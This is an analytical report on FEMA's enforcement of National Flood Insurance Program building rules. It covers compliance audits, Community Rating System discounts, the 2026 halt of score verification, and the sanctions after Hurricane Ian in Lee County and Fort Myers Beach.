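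Reuters used a different measure and found that newer buildings produced 27% of flood insurance claims in high-risk areas between 2000 and 2015, at a cost of $9.5 billion in 2017 dollars. A newer building should rarely flood if its builder followed the rules, so these claims may point to violations. But a newer building can also flood because the map was wrong or the water rose above the base flood elevation, and the figure doesn't separate these causes.

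For older houses, the main evidence is a Houston Chronicle investigation of more than 36,000 claims on frequently flooded properties, summarized in Claims Journal (2018). About 16% of the properties showed evidence of substantial damage from at least one earlier flood. The newspaper concluded that officials often set damage estimates too low, which let people move back in without raising their houses. This fits the incentives around the 50% threshold. But a large claim is only indirect evidence of substantial damage, because an adjuster and a local official can value the same damage differently.

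Audits provide the most direct evidence. Reuters obtained summaries of 6,253 audits from 2009 to 2016, and auditors had found serious issues in about 800 of them, or 13%. That rate is not a reliable estimate for all 22,000 communities, because auditors are supposed to favor risky places, which pushes it up, but see only some of the buildings and files, which pushes it down.

The Times article also found that several local officials had never heard about the buildings on FEMA's list, a smaller finding but the one I would give the most weight.

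In Poquoson, Virginia, the list had 469 homes, about a tenth of the city's total, and the floodplain manager said FEMA had not raised the issue. In Cape May County, New Jersey, the list had 3,308 buildings, and an official did not believe the number. FEMA had the addresses of suspect buildings in its insurance files, but it could confirm a violation only through an audit. It audited 610 communities in 2019, down from about 1,500 a year in the early 1990s.

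### What happened when auditors looked closely

After tens of thousands of homes around Baton Rouge, Louisiana, flooded in August 2016, FEMA sent auditors to check how local governments had decided which houses were substantially damaged. The Advocate's *Post-2016 flood home restorations under scrutiny in East Baton Rouge Parish* (2021) reports that officials in Livingston Parish had not finished the damage assessments, and that owners had repaired badly damaged homes at their old height. FEMA flagged more than 1,000 property owners in East Baton Rouge for similar reasons.

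FEMA said no other local government hit by that flood had the same problem. Neighboring Ascension Parish did well in its audit because it had documented its assessments thoroughly. So auditors can detect missed substantial damage and recognize which communities assessed damage properly.

They did so late, however. Livingston's officials learned of the possible consequences around 2019, but the parish didn't write to the 1,221 homeowners until April 2021. The owners had long since finished their repairs, so correcting a damage estimate five years late may mean lifting a finished house instead of changing a building permit. The mayor of East Baton Rouge declined to send letters and asked the parish's members of Congress for help.

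FEMA can strongly suspect a violation without confirming it, as happened in Monroe County, which covers the Florida Keys. Owners there often turned the space under a raised house into extra rooms, which the rules forbid. According to Reuters, FEMA first noticed problems in the 1980s, and by 1995 its auditors had found that the illegal rooms were widespread. But someone has to go inside an enclosure to confirm that it is an apartment and not a garage.

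In 2002 the county agreed to a pilot program to inspect about 5,700 properties. Owners had to request an inspection before renewing their flood insurance and accept one to get a building permit. Residents complained that they could not sell their homes, and contractors said people were putting off improvements. Both groups lobbied the state legislature to ban the inspections tied to permits. When the program ended in 2013, inspectors had seen only half the properties.

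### The redesigned audit

FEMA began redesigning its audits in fiscal year 2020. According to FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Compliance Audit Program Interim Guidance* (2023), it had audited 34% of communities in the previous five years and wanted to reach 60%. The 34% appears to include phone contacts, which would explain why it is higher than the Reuters figure. The new process saves time by starting with a phone call and sending an auditor only where the answers cause concern.

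A local official first fills in a questionnaire, which does not count toward the score, and the auditor compares the community's ordinance with a checklist. The auditor then phones and works through a fixed set of questions. Do staff check the planned floor height against the base flood elevation? Do they issue stop-work orders? Did they make substantial damage decisions after the last disaster? A spreadsheet turns the answers into a percentage, and the 2023 guidance ties the next step to the result:

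| Score | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Below 60% | Full evaluation, in person or by video |
| 60% to 80% | Review of a sample of permits and other documents, or a full evaluation |
| Above 80% | The audit ends, unless a worrying answer leads the auditor to look further |

In a full evaluation, the auditor tours the floodplain as before and counts problems in 14 categories, such as low floors, missing flood openings and unpermitted fill. Helping the community correct them is now a separate phase that begins only after the audit. A community still working on the problems after five years is due for a new audit.

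The audit's weak point is that a community scoring above 80% can finish it before anyone has looked at a permit or a building. If an official mistakenly says that staff always check floor heights, the audit misses the house at 11 feet on the riverside lot. The phone call is least useful in the towns that worry the skeptics, because officials there can give the answers that earn a high score.

FEMA tried the new process in 15 communities in seven states in 2022. Auditors scored each community with the new tools and compared the result with a conventional audit. FEMA's *NFIP Compliance Audit Usability Tests* reports that most participants agreed or were neutral when asked whether the scores were accurate, and that six of the seven states thought the tools could safely identify communities that did not need a full audit. These findings are participants' opinions, and FEMA did not report how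 many known violations the phone stage missed, though the comparison could have shown that.

Some participants wanted the score to reflect the ordinance review, the documents and any violations in finished buildings. FEMA declined for the time being, mainly because of cost. It also decided not to attach rewards or penalties to the score. That removes one reason for officials to give overly favorable answers, although a low score still leads to closer scrutiny.

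GAO has closed all four of the recommendations it made in 2020. It closed two after FEMA supplied new procedures in June 2023 for collecting substantial damage data and for sharing data with communities. It closed the other two after FEMA provided evidence of the new audit guidance in April 2024 and of a modernized Community Information System that September. FEMA said the new system tracks violations more consistently and moves communities toward sanctions instead of leaving records open for years. GAO was checking whether FEMA had made the recommended changes, so we can't infer from the closures whether auditors now find more violations.

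### The shift to state auditors

FEMA had planned to use the new audits everywhere from July 1, 2025, according to its *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Compliance Audit Reports* (2024). The grant terms in FEMA's *Community Assistance Program* (2026) instead apply the process to audits opened after July 1, 2026. From that date, state and territorial agencies, not FEMA, conduct every audit up to the point of enforcement.

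The change may be modest in states like Florida and Texas, which already did most of the visits. But FEMA itself audited Livingston and East Baton Rouge after the 2016 flood. Under the new terms a state agency would do that job, and it might find it harder to tell thousands of the state's own flood victims that they had rebuilt illegally.

The task has grown, but FEMA is offering $15 million for the year, the same as the year before. Most states must add at least 25%. The federal share is about $660 per participating community, and it must also pay for training, help with ordinances and support after disasters. ASFPM's *New FEMA NOFOs Bring CAP Changes, CTP Funding Cuts* (2026) criticized FEMA for announcing the terms on June 30, a day before they took effect, without meaningful input from the states. States can no longer use the federal money for professional certifications or for sending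 staff to conferences.

The states would need to audit about 2,700 communities a year to cover 60% in five years. FEMA says they conduct more than 2,000 audits in a typical year, so the target is achievable if most audits are short. FEMA evidently expects short audits, since in 2024 it predicted 4,000 a year at 12 hours each, while a conventional visit could take up to seven days on site.

The grant terms may also encourage short audits. Each state agrees to targets for the number of audits it opens and closes, and it can meet them with phone calls that reveal no violations. Every violation it finds means more follow-up work for the same staff.

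FEMA does not appear to have published any results from the new audits as of December 2026. Average scores would be weak evidence of whether the audits catch violations, because the scores depend largely on what local officials report. A better test would be to pick random communities that scored above 80%, have auditors inspect their files and buildings anyway, and publish how many violations the phone calls had missed.

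## Are the discounts larger than the risk reduction behind them?

Compliance audits test whether a community meets the minimum standards. Premium discounts depend on the community's points, which ISO, the private company that rated communities for FEMA, confirmed in a separate check.

People who call a town's rating inflated may mean one of three things. The town may hold points for work it never did or has stopped doing. The work it did may not have made any insured building safer. Or its residents may get 25% off their premiums when the town has reduced their risk by much less. The evidence that towns claim false points is weak, but there is much better evidence that the discounts don't match the risk.

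### Do towns hold points they have not earned?

In FEMA's standard application letter, a town promises to cooperate with ISO so that its credits are "fully earned and warranted". According to a presentation by Geosyntec Consultants, an engineering firm, only towns in Classes 1 to 4 had a full review every three years, and a Class 5 town went five years between visits.

FEMA tells local officials that at the next annual recertification they must disclose any activity they have dropped, but that it normally reviews changes only at its next visit. Towns can ask for credit for new measures at any time, so FEMA learns about improvements quickly, but it learns about lapses between visits only if the town reports them. If a Class 5 town stopped inspecting its drains a year after a visit and didn't report it, the town could keep the points for another four years.

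There is no good basis yet for calling false scores either common or rare. In 2023, GAO analyzed the design of the discounts, not whether particular towns deserved their scores. The results of verification visits are in separate reports for each community, such as FEMA's *CRS Cycle Verification Report* (2025) for St. Augustine, Florida. A researcher could use a few hundred of these to compare each town's points before and after the visit. Large drops for the same activity in many towns would be suspicious, though a drop would not prove that a town had claimed points falsely, because FEMA also changes the scoring between visits.

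Downgrades are a poor substitute for such a count. Bellaire, Texas, fell from Class 7 to Class 10 in October 2021 because it had filed its paperwork late, according to a post on its mayor's blog, *City on fast track to restoring CRS* (2021). Most residents lost a 15% discount although their flood risk had not changed. The better-known dispute over the discount in Lee County, Florida, was about how the county enforced the minimum standards, not about inflated points.

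### Points for work that does not protect insured buildings

GAO found that only four of the 19 activities reduce potential damage to buildings the NFIP already insures. These are planning for flood hazards, buying buildings and moving them out of the floodplain, raising or floodproofing buildings, and maintaining drainage. FEMA officials told GAO that the rating system improves resilience to future floods but does little to reduce expected losses on properties that are already insured.

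The example town described earlier has 2,580 points and a 25% discount. The table sorts the town's points by whether GAO thinks the activity that earned them protects insured buildings.

| Measure | Points | Protects buildings already insured, according to GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Floodplain management plan | 250 | Yes |
| Drainage inspection and maintenance | 200 | Yes |
| Riverside land kept as open space | 650 | No |
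| Stricter building rules | 480 | No |
| Construction records, map service, advice and outreach | 480 | No |
| Stormwater management and flood data | 320 | No |
| Flood warning and response | 200 | No |

The town would keep only 450 points, too few even for Class 9, so its residents would get no discount. The town is invented, but in Borsky and Hennighausen's data, real towns also earn few of their points from buyouts and raised buildings.

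GAO's list is rough, and parts of it are debatable. It includes planning, which does not keep water out of a house until someone carries out the plan, and omits flood warnings, which may give a family a few hours to carry insured belongings upstairs. Stricter building rules also apply to some existing houses, when owners rebuild after substantial damage. The example town might therefore deserve some credit for measures that GAO leaves out.

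The main objection to GAO's test is that it ignores the losses a town prevents by controlling new construction. If a town keeps a riverside field open, nobody builds the 50 houses that might have flooded there. If it requires new houses to be built a foot higher, each one should flood less often for as long as it stands. FEMA can rarely refuse to insure a badly placed building once it exists, so preventing its construction may be the cheapest protection. A rating system that counted only existing buildings would give a town no credit for rejecting a risky new subdivision.

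GAO agrees that these activities have value but objects to rewarding them with premium discounts. An NFIP policy lasts a year, and its premium is supposed to cover that year's expected costs. Keeping a field open does not generally make an existing house across town less likely to flood this year, so the discount pays today's owners for losses that other people will avoid later. That may be a good use of public money, but most of the money comes from policyholders in other towns, who have no particular duty to fund it.

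GAO has the stronger argument about who should pay, but it is less clear that another kind of reward would last. A discount continues each year without a new decision by Congress or FEMA, whereas a grant depends on both. ASFPM reported in March 2026 that FEMA had never invited applications for the 2025 round of Flood Mitigation Assistance, which pays to protect insured buildings, even though Congress had provided the money. If FEMA had moved the reward for open space into a similar grant, towns might have received nothing that year.

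### Counting the same protection twice

Some of the protection that earns a town points also lowers the premiums of individual buildings. Risk Rating 2.0 accounts for a building's elevation, the height of its first floor, its flood openings and the location of its machinery. If a town helps owners raise their houses, their premiums fall because the houses are higher, and the community discount then reduces those premiums again. Neighbors whose houses are still at ground level get the discount too.

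Suppose a ground-level house in a Class 5 town costs the NFIP an average of $2,000 a year, and a nearby house, identical except that its owner has raised it, costs $800. For simplicity, the table leaves out the increase in all premiums that pays for the discounts.

| | Ground-level house | Raised house |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost | $2,000 | $800 |
| Premium before the community discount | $2,000 | $800 |
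| Community discount of 25% | $500 | $200 |
| Premium paid | $1,500 | $600 |

The raised house's premium is already $1,200 lower because of its elevation. The community discount then takes that premium below the house's expected cost. But the discount is a percentage of the premium, so the riskier of two houses in the same town, here the ground-level one, always gets the larger discount in dollars.

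By GAO's standard, a discount should match the reduction in losses for each property. The law requires only that FEMA base the discounts on the estimated reduction in flood risk from the community's measures. It leaves the details to FEMA, which could therefore change the whole discount scale without asking Congress.

GAO concluded that the discounts are not closely linked to the reduction in risk, and that people who receive them are likely paying too little for their risk. It did not estimate how far the discounts exceed the risk reduction. FEMA had not calculated how much the other 15 activities reduce losses.

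The studies of claims cannot supply the missing number. Even if claims in a Class 7 town were 15% lower, matching its discount, some of that reduction would come from higher floors that Risk Rating 2.0 already prices. *Protect the National Flood Insurance Program's Community Rating System* (2026), from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank, defends the system by citing a reduction of almost 6% in Class 5 communities on the Gulf Coast. But Class 5 carries a 25% discount, so if the figure is right, the discount is about four times the reduction. However, the figure rests on a handful of towns and may be much too low.

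The more accurately FEMA prices individual buildings, the less risk reduction is left for a community discount to reflect. A discount would still make sense for protection not already reflected in a building's premium, such as a drainage channel that the town keeps clear. FEMA would have to estimate how much the channel lowers expected losses and for which houses. Most owners in town would then get no discount for it, and might care less whether the council kept paying for the work. The flat discount is inaccurate, but it gives every policyholder in town a financial interest in the town's rating.

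### Who gains and who pays

Since FEMA raises other premiums to pay for the discounts, an oversized discount mainly moves money between policyholders. Economists used about 38 million yearly policy records for single-family houses from 2009 to 2019 to estimate how much money moved. To estimate what each household would have paid without the rating system, they removed each discount, then lowered all premiums by the same percentage until the total matched what the NFIP had collected.

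About two-thirds of the policies were in rated communities, yet 65% of policyholders paid more because of the system, so many of those who paid more had a discount. An owner saves money only if their discount is larger than the average across all policies, including those with no discount.

Suppose ten identical policies each cost the NFIP $1,000 a year, with five in Class 7 towns, two in Class 9 towns and three in unrated towns. The average discount is 8.5%, so to cover its costs the NFIP has to set the premium before discounts at $1,000 ÷ 0.915, or $1,093.

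| Community | Policies | Discount | Premium paid | Compared with no rating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 7 | 5 | 15% | $929 | $71 less |
| Class 9 | 2 | 5% | $1,038 | $38 more |
| Unrated | 3 | None | $1,093 | $93 more |

Seven of the ten owners see a discount on their bill, but only five save money. Residents of a town that has just reached Class 9 get 5% off, but they may still pay more than if the rating system did not exist. They would pay even more if the town left the system.

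The sums were small for most households. In a year, 95% of households gained no more than $214 or lost no more than $156, which is at most 0.3% of average household income. The median household lost $12. One reason is that fewer than 1% of policies had a discount above 25%, so the transfers would grow if many towns reached the best classes. The data end before FEMA extended the full discount to owners outside the special flood hazard area.

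Communities with larger and better-educated populations tended to gain, while rural areas and places with higher incomes tended to lose. Money also moved toward places with more flood risk, which makes living there slightly cheaper, but the economists doubted the amounts were large enough to affect where people live.

They also found that communities with federal grants for reducing hazards had about 68 more points than others. The link was strongest for buyouts and drainage, which are expensive. When a grant funds such work, federal taxpayers pay for much of it, and policyholders elsewhere pay for the discount it earns. But the comparison was largely between different communities in the same state, and a town whose staff are good at winning grants is probably good at collecting points too.

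Small transfers do not show that the discounts are accurate, because the economists measured how much money moved between households, not whether the towns had reduced their risk enough to justify the discounts. Yearly caps on premium increases also hide some of the transfer until more policies reach their full-risk premiums.

### How FEMA responded to GAO

GAO recommended that FEMA count only activities that reduce flood risk toward the discounts, and that it build the discounts into each full-risk premium, using an estimate of the losses avoided. It also recommended that FEMA look for other ways to encourage useful activities that would no longer earn a discount.

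The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, and FEMA was already redesigning the system. FEMA had drawn up alternatives by September 2024 and asked the public about them that fall. It finished a report on other incentives by March 2025, and GAO closed the second recommendation on that basis. GAO had recommended only that FEMA evaluate the options, so FEMA has not yet offered any town a different reward.

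The recommendation to recalculate the discounts was still open in February 2026. In September 2025, FEMA said it was finalizing the new design and expected to start using it by December 2027. Towns that plan to spend money to improve their ratings therefore don't know which activities will count in two years. CEPR criticizes the FEMA Review Council's report for recommending "modernizing" the system without explaining how it would work alongside the proposed move to private insurance. Private insurers generally ignore community ratings and price each property with their own models.

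### How the checks stopped

The system's reliance on one contractor had already caused trouble in 2024, when services were disrupted from April 1 to May 12 and FEMA staff could give only limited help. In a June update, FEMA (2024) said communities should have kept up their work in the meantime. It postponed their deadlines and promised not to penalize anyone for missing one during the disruption. Upgrades due that October went ahead because FEMA had already processed them, but some due in April 2025 faced delays. FEMA did not explain the cause.

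The cancellation of ISO's contract, which ASFPM reported in early March 2026, was more serious. ISO had run the rating system since 1990. Upgrades and new applications stopped, along with the recertifications and visits. ASFPM expected the halt to last until FEMA hired another contractor, did the work itself or got the law changed, but doubted that FEMA had enough staff to do the work. ASFPM blamed negligence or incompetence among the leaders of FEMA or its parent department.

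On March 20 Verisk, ISO's parent company, told the town of Peterborough, New Hampshire, that FEMA had stopped funding the contractor's work, according to the Ledger-Transcript, a local newspaper. FEMA responded with a press release that accused the contractor of spreading false information and said the agency had no plans to end the rating system. A regional official assured Peterborough that all existing discounts would continue, including the town's 10%.

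Dickey (2026) noted in *Lake County appeals to lawmakers regarding flood insurance premium discounts* that FEMA's release did not directly address the state of the contract. The closest FEMA came to giving a reason was saying only that it was "exploring ways to streamline" the process. FEMA's and ASFPM's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because FEMA was addressing whether residents would keep their discounts, while ASFPM was mostly addressing whether anyone would check them.

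Lake County, Florida, had been due to move from a 15% to a 20% discount on October 1. Its floodplain administrator said the upgrade was on hold, and in April the county commissioners voted to ask their members of Congress to restore the funding. Lewes, Delaware, and Riverside County, California, got their upgrades, so FEMA can evidently still issue new ratings. But ISO may have finished the reviews for those upgrades before it lost the contract, so the upgrades do not show that verification has resumed.

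It is still unclear who, if anyone, now verifies the scores. The flood insurance headlines on ASFPM's news page through October 22, 2026 mentioned no replacement contractor, but that is only weak evidence that there is none.

### What a discount means when nobody re-checks the score

A town's discount reflects what the town was doing when it was last checked. Regular visits keep that information at most five years old for most towns. If the visits don't happen, the information gets older and FEMA keeps taking 25% off premiums in a town that might no longer qualify.

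Some measures are more likely than others to last if no one checks on them. The example town's riverside land will probably stay open, and its building rules will stay on the books, but outreach, drain inspections and flood warnings need staff and money every year. If the town dropped its outreach without reporting it, it would have 2,380 points and belong in Class 6. An owner with the median full-risk premium would then get a discount $64 a year larger than the town had earned, and other policyholders in the state would cover the difference.

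The freeze also hurts towns that have improved. If Lake County's new measures have earned it a 20% discount, a resident with the same premium pays $64 a year too much until FEMA recognizes them. The freeze also gives councils less reason to pass a stricter ordinance or maintain their drainage budgets.

The pause may also have stopped the yearly review of construction certificates, which is part of recertification. If so, FEMA has one less way to find houses built too low.

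## Does FEMA penalize communities that fail to comply?

FEMA rarely penalizes communities for poor enforcement. From the program's creation in 1968 to November 2019, it put 77 communities on probation and suspended 12 for failing to enforce their building rules, according to The New York Times. With more than 22,000 communities in the program, that is about one probation for every 290 communities in half a century.

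In January 2017, Reuters found 119 communities with serious violations that had long gone unresolved, more than the total FEMA had ever put on probation. The low number of penalties therefore probably doesn't mean that few communities deserved one.

In April 2024, FEMA had five communities on probation for poor enforcement, according to its *Notices of Suspended Eligibility*. They were Canyon County, Idaho; Island County, Washington; Belt, Montana; Kirkland, Illinois; and Moffett, the Oklahoma town with nine policies. By mid-2025, FEMA had added Fort Myers Beach, Florida, according to its *National Flood Insurance Community Status and Public Notification*. The only community then suspended for poor enforcement was Logan County, Colorado, whose suspension began in March 2023.

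These figures leave out communities that FEMA suspends for missing the deadline to adopt a new map or ordinance. Those suspensions follow a fixed timetable, so they are a poor guide to how FEMA treats unsafe building.

### Why FEMA would rather help

FEMA officials told GAO that they preferred to work with a community on its problems and considered probation and suspension "a last resort", so FEMA's guidance set no deadline for moving to sanctions.

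The new record system that FEMA described to GAO in September 2024 was meant to change this, but by mid-2025 the probation list had grown by only one community.

Rachel Sears, then director of FEMA's floodplain management division, defended the cautious approach, telling The New York Times that expelling a community does not make its houses safer and that owners of houses built too low already pay higher premiums. But those premiums do not penalize the officials who approved the houses. Chad Berginnis of ASFPM worried that other towns would see FEMA do nothing and decide they could ignore the rules too.

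Livingston Parish, Louisiana, is a good test of this approach. According to Sears, owners there rebuilt more than 3,000 homes too low after the 2016 flood. By 2020 the main penalty was the $50 surcharge. The parish president, Layton Ricks, conceded that the parish had probably broken some rules, but said the goal had been to get people back into their homes, including couples in their seventies and eighties. A $50 surcharge is unlikely to change what an official in that position decides.

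### Kirkland's 20 years of warnings

In the 1990s a landowner in Kirkland filled in marshland and built houses on it, ignoring warnings from FEMA and the state. The village president, Ryan Block, told The New York Times that FEMA spent more than 20 years warning the village to fix the problem before putting it on probation in 2016. Block did not know why FEMA had waited. After the probation began, local officials started making the repairs FEMA wanted and spent $600,000 restoring the wetlands.

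The surcharge alone cannot explain that spending, because at $50 per policy, Kirkland would have needed 12,000 policies to owe $600,000 in a year. Its officials more likely feared suspension or wanted to end the embarrassment. Either way, the village responded to probation after two decades of warnings had failed. If FEMA had imposed probation in the 1990s, the village might have stopped the subdivision before the houses were finished.

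Kirkland was still on the probation list in mid-2025. By then, an owner who had kept a policy throughout would have paid about $450 in surcharges, most of it after the village started the repairs.

### Lee County after Hurricane Ian

The best-documented recent case began when Hurricane Ian struck Lee County, Florida, on September 28, 2022. The county government, which governs the unincorporated areas, had a Class 5 rating and a 25% discount. Four municipalities in the county also had discounts: Bonita Springs, Cape Coral, Estero and Fort Myers Beach.

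In February 2023, FEMA (2023) reminded the county in writing that failing to enforce the substantial damage rule could lead to a worse rating class, probation or suspension. FEMA staff visited in March and learned that the county assessed damage only when an owner applied for a permit. In a June letter, *Floodplain Management Post-Disaster Visit* (2023), FEMA officials pointed out that some owners never apply, and estimated from insurance claims and disaster aid records that as many as 6,240 homes in the unincorporated county might be substantially damaged.

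That fall FEMA teams toured the county's flood zones and listed 590 sites where they saw recent or ongoing rebuilding but had no permit records. In December FEMA gave the county until January 12, 2024, to send the records. FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2023) said that failure to send them "will lead to enforcement action", starting with the loss of the discount.

On March 28, 2024, FEMA telephoned the five local governments to tell them that their discounts would end on October 1. It sent formal letters on April 8. In its letter to the county, FEMA (2024) cited a large amount of unpermitted work and missing permit records. It also found that the county had failed to decide whether damaged buildings were substantially damaged, or to keep records of those decisions.

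The chair of the county commission, Mike Greenwell, said the decision seemed "punitive", according to WGCU's *Lee: FEMA removing flood insurance discounts hits residents*. Cape Coral's mayor, John Gunter, called FEMA "the villain in this nightmare". Two senators and two representatives from Florida urged FEMA to keep the discounts and meet with local leaders (Scott, Rubio and colleagues, 2024).

### Did FEMA give enough warning?

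In Lee County's *Proposed retrograde of areas most impacted by Hurricane Ian* (2024), the five governments told FEMA they had received no specific details of any failings. They also said no earlier contact with FEMA had suggested problems serious enough to cost them their discounts. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the three letters FEMA sent the county in 2023.

Lee County made a better argument on April 11 in its *April 8, 2024, NFIP Minimum Floodplain Management Standards Findings Reports* (2024). The county acknowledged that FEMA had warned it about the discounts in some requests, but said it had sent documents, heard nothing back and taken the silence as approval. It also said FEMA had left some of those documents out of its evaluation. The Miami Herald's *Southwest Florida may keep flood insurance discounts after all as FEMA reevaluates* reported that talks between the two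 sides had revealed a series of "miscommunications".

Cape Coral also disputed FEMA's count. According to the Cape Coral Breeze editorial *FEMA muddies recovery waters*, the city had resolved 184 of the 238 properties FEMA had asked about. FEMA treated the other 54 as unpermitted work, while the city was still checking whether any of them broke the rules.

However, the city had reported only 69 findings of substantial damage since the storm, against 39,017 permits issued in its special flood hazard area. Many of those permits may have been unrelated to storm damage, so the ratio does not prove that officials were lenient, but it is low enough to justify a closer look.

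The county had a stronger objection to FEMA's criticism of how it assessed damage. In a reply to Senator Rick Scott, FEMA (2024) confirmed that a community may inspect buildings soon after a disaster or wait until owners apply for permits. Either way, it must require a permit for every repair in the hazard area. The county could therefore wait for applications, but it could not ignore owners who rebuilt without applying.

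### How the county kept its discount

FEMA first gave the five governments until May 9 to respond, then until June 10. On July 19 it postponed the loss of their discounts and set a new deadline of November 18. A government that missed this deadline would now go on probation as well as lose its discount.

By then FEMA had reviewed the county's permit files for 414 buildings. Its July letter, *National Flood Insurance Program Participation* (2024), reported that 10% were complete, 31% were the subject of local enforcement cases and 59% would need follow-up later.

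In 172 of the files, the county had issued individual permits without recording the total cost of repairs. That makes the 50% rule easy to evade. For example, an owner could repair a $200,000 house under two permits, for $60,000 and $50,000. Each is below the $100,000 threshold, but together they exceed it.

FEMA also pressured local leaders through their voters. In August it had a letter sent to every policyholder in the five communities about the possible surcharge and loss of discounts. The sample letters in FEMA's *Potential probation from the National Flood Insurance Program* (2024) urged residents to support their community's efforts and contact local officials about any unpermitted repairs.

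In November, FEMA's regional administrator, Robert Samaan (2024), told the county in a further letter, *National Flood Insurance Program Participation*, that its documents were "sufficient" and that it would not go on probation. He added that staff would keep monitoring unresolved enforcement cases and substantially damaged buildings that did not yet comply. The county therefore kept its 25% discount while some buildings still broke the rules.

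WGCU's *FEMA announces Fort Myers Beach removal off National Flood Insurance Program probation* reports that only Fort Myers Beach went on probation. The table shows this outcome alongside the share of unpermitted work that FEMA initially found at the sites it checked, according to the Cape Coral Breeze.

| Local government | Sites with unpermitted work | Result in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estero | 58% | No probation |
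| Bonita Springs | 50% | No probation |
| Unincorporated Lee County | 25% | No probation |
| Cape Coral | 23% | No probation |
| Fort Myers Beach | 21% | Probation |

FEMA singled out Fort Myers Beach because it had corrected less than the other governments by the deadline, even though it started with the lowest share of violations.

### What Fort Myers Beach had to correct

FEMA had given Fort Myers Beach five tasks. In its November letter to the town, also titled *National Flood Insurance Program Participation* (2024), FEMA accepted that the town had produced a plan to fix its violations and a process for handling substantial damage in future disasters. But the town had not finished checking its post-storm construction, shown that it was pursuing violators, or removed structures that it should never have permitted in the flood zone.

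*FEMA puts Fort Myers Beach on probation* (Mayberg, 2024) reports that the town council wanted more time for a beachfront restaurant whose bar had operated out of a storage container since the hurricane. One local leader suggested waiting for help from the incoming presidential administration, but FEMA refused the extension. The town also had to remove its own town hall trailers.

Fort Myers Beach's probation began on November 18, 2024, and the town lost its 25% discount on April 1, 2025. On April 28, FEMA announced that probation would end on November 18, according to the Town of Fort Myers Beach's *FMBeach Newsletter* (2025). The town was still taking some owners to court at the time of the announcement, according to Beach Talk Radio News' *FEMA To End Town Probation in November*.

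FEMA audited the town again in July 2025 and found more to fix. According to the Fort Myers Beach Observer's *FEMA officials visit Fort Myers Beach for site visit* (2025), the town had to remove the remaining temporary structures that broke the rules and document how it decided whether buildings were substantially damaged. It also had to deal with private firms that had not submitted the elevation certificates required during construction. *Fort Myers Beach to be taken off FEMA probation* (Mayberg, 2025) reports that by November, FEMA was satisfied that the town had addressed every issue from the July visit.

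The town's manager and deputy manager write in an article for ICMA that staff from several departments met twice a week to go through the problem properties one by one. Staff contacted owners first, then sent violation notices and took holdouts before a special magistrate. The town also improved its permit tracking and put its elevation records in one place.

The managers say that most of the remaining properties eventually complied, but that many homeowners needed only a retroactive permit or a missing document. They do not say how many owners raised their houses, so the article is better evidence that the town fixed its permit system than that it made its houses safer.

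FEMA also told the managers that the town would not be penalized because a few owners refused to comply, as long as it had done everything it could. This is fair to the town, but it means some buildings may still violate the rules when probation ends.

FEMA restored the discount sooner than it had threatened. In November 2024 it told the town to wait at least two years from the start of probation before reapplying to the rating system, but in December 2025 it returned the town to Class 5, with the 25% discount to resume on April 1, 2026. WGCU's *Return of Class 5 flood insurance rating was a surprise* (2025) reports that the decision surprised the town. FEMA may have been rewarding fast work. It may also have been responding to politics, since the mayor had thanked three members of Congress for supporting the town in its dealings with the agency. Whatever the reason, other towns now have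 less reason to believe FEMA will enforce a two-year wait.

### What each penalty costs

At the median full-risk premium of $1,288, losing a 25% discount costs an owner $322 a year, more than six times the probation surcharge. The table also shows the total cost of each penalty for all 51,103 policies in unincorporated Lee County, using the county's own estimate for the lost discount.

| Penalty | Cost per policy each year | Cost across unincorporated Lee County each year |
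|---|---|---|
| Probation surcharge | $50 | $2.6 million |
| Loss of a 25% discount | $322 | $14 million to $17 million |

The county's estimate works out to $274 to $333 per policy, so $322 is realistic there. Owners whose premium increases are capped would lose less. The five governments told FEMA that residents and insurance brokers had reported that many policyholders were not getting the discount.

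An owner in Fort Myers Beach who had been getting the full $322 would have lost it for one year and paid the surcharge once, for a total of $372. An owner would notice that, but it is far too little to make someone spend tens of thousands of dollars raising a house. If the penalty works, it is because the total loss across the community is large enough to make its leaders act against the few owners who broke the rules.

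In Cape Coral, an extreme example, the city's discount was worth $7 million to $8 million a year, and the dispute was over 54 properties. That is at least about $130,000 a year per property, more than the $90,000 that raising a house costs in the earlier example. The Cape Coral Breeze thought it absurd that 54 properties in a city of 100,056 homes could make everyone lose the discount. This is unfair to the other owners, but it gives the city a strong reason to settle all 54 cases.

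The unfairness affects people like Susan Hayes, who told Fox 4 about paying $8,700 for a year's flood insurance on a house still under construction in Fort Myers Beach. "They're punishing us because of Ian?" she asked.

FEMA can use this penalty only on communities that have a discount to lose. These communities hold most policies but make up only about 7% of all communities. For the other 93%, FEMA has no community-wide penalty between the $50 surcharge and suspension.

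### Why FEMA hesitates to suspend a community

Suspension would hurt far more people than the discount penalty. If FEMA suspended unincorporated Lee County, its 51,103 policyholders could not renew, and more than $13 billion of flood coverage would expire within a year. Most of those people had nothing to do with the 590 sites on FEMA's list. Roy Wright, who ran the flood insurance program until 2018, told The New York Times that nobody is in a hurry to take insurance away from a whole community "if only 1% of them are bad actors".

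The damage would spread through the mortgage market, because buyers in the hazard area could not get new federally backed loans. A bank could still lend its own money, but it might not want to keep a 30-year loan secured by a house that could flood.

Suspension also conflicts with FEMA's other job, helping places recover from disasters. The agency is most likely to find widespread violations after a flood, when residents most need insurance and aid. Wright added that members of Congress would demand an explanation. They did so within a week of FEMA's announcement that it would take away Lee County's discount.

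Suspension also might not make anyone safer. A suspended community has already lost its insurance, so it has good reason to keep enforcing the federal minimum standards only if it hopes to rejoin or values the rules for their own sake. Local officials know that FEMA has all these reasons not to suspend communities, so the threat of suspension is weaker than its consequences would suggest.

### Weak sanctions or a credible threat?

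The age of unresolved violations is better evidence of how seriously communities take FEMA's threats than the number of sanctions. Sanctions could be rare because communities fear them and fix their violations, or because FEMA is lenient and communities ignore it. But communities that feared punishment would not leave serious problems unresolved for years. The 119 old cases in 2017, Kirkland's two decades of warnings and the houses in Livingston Parish all suggest that the threat was weak for most of the program's history.

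Lee County is the best evidence that FEMA's threats can improve compliance. After FEMA threatened the discounts, the county produced hundreds of permit files, and four of the five governments did enough to avoid probation. Fort Myers Beach did not and lost its discount, but it did most of what FEMA wanted within a year. The $50 surcharge probably had little to do with it. The Fort Myers Beach mayor's stated priority after the April 2025 announcement was getting the discount back.

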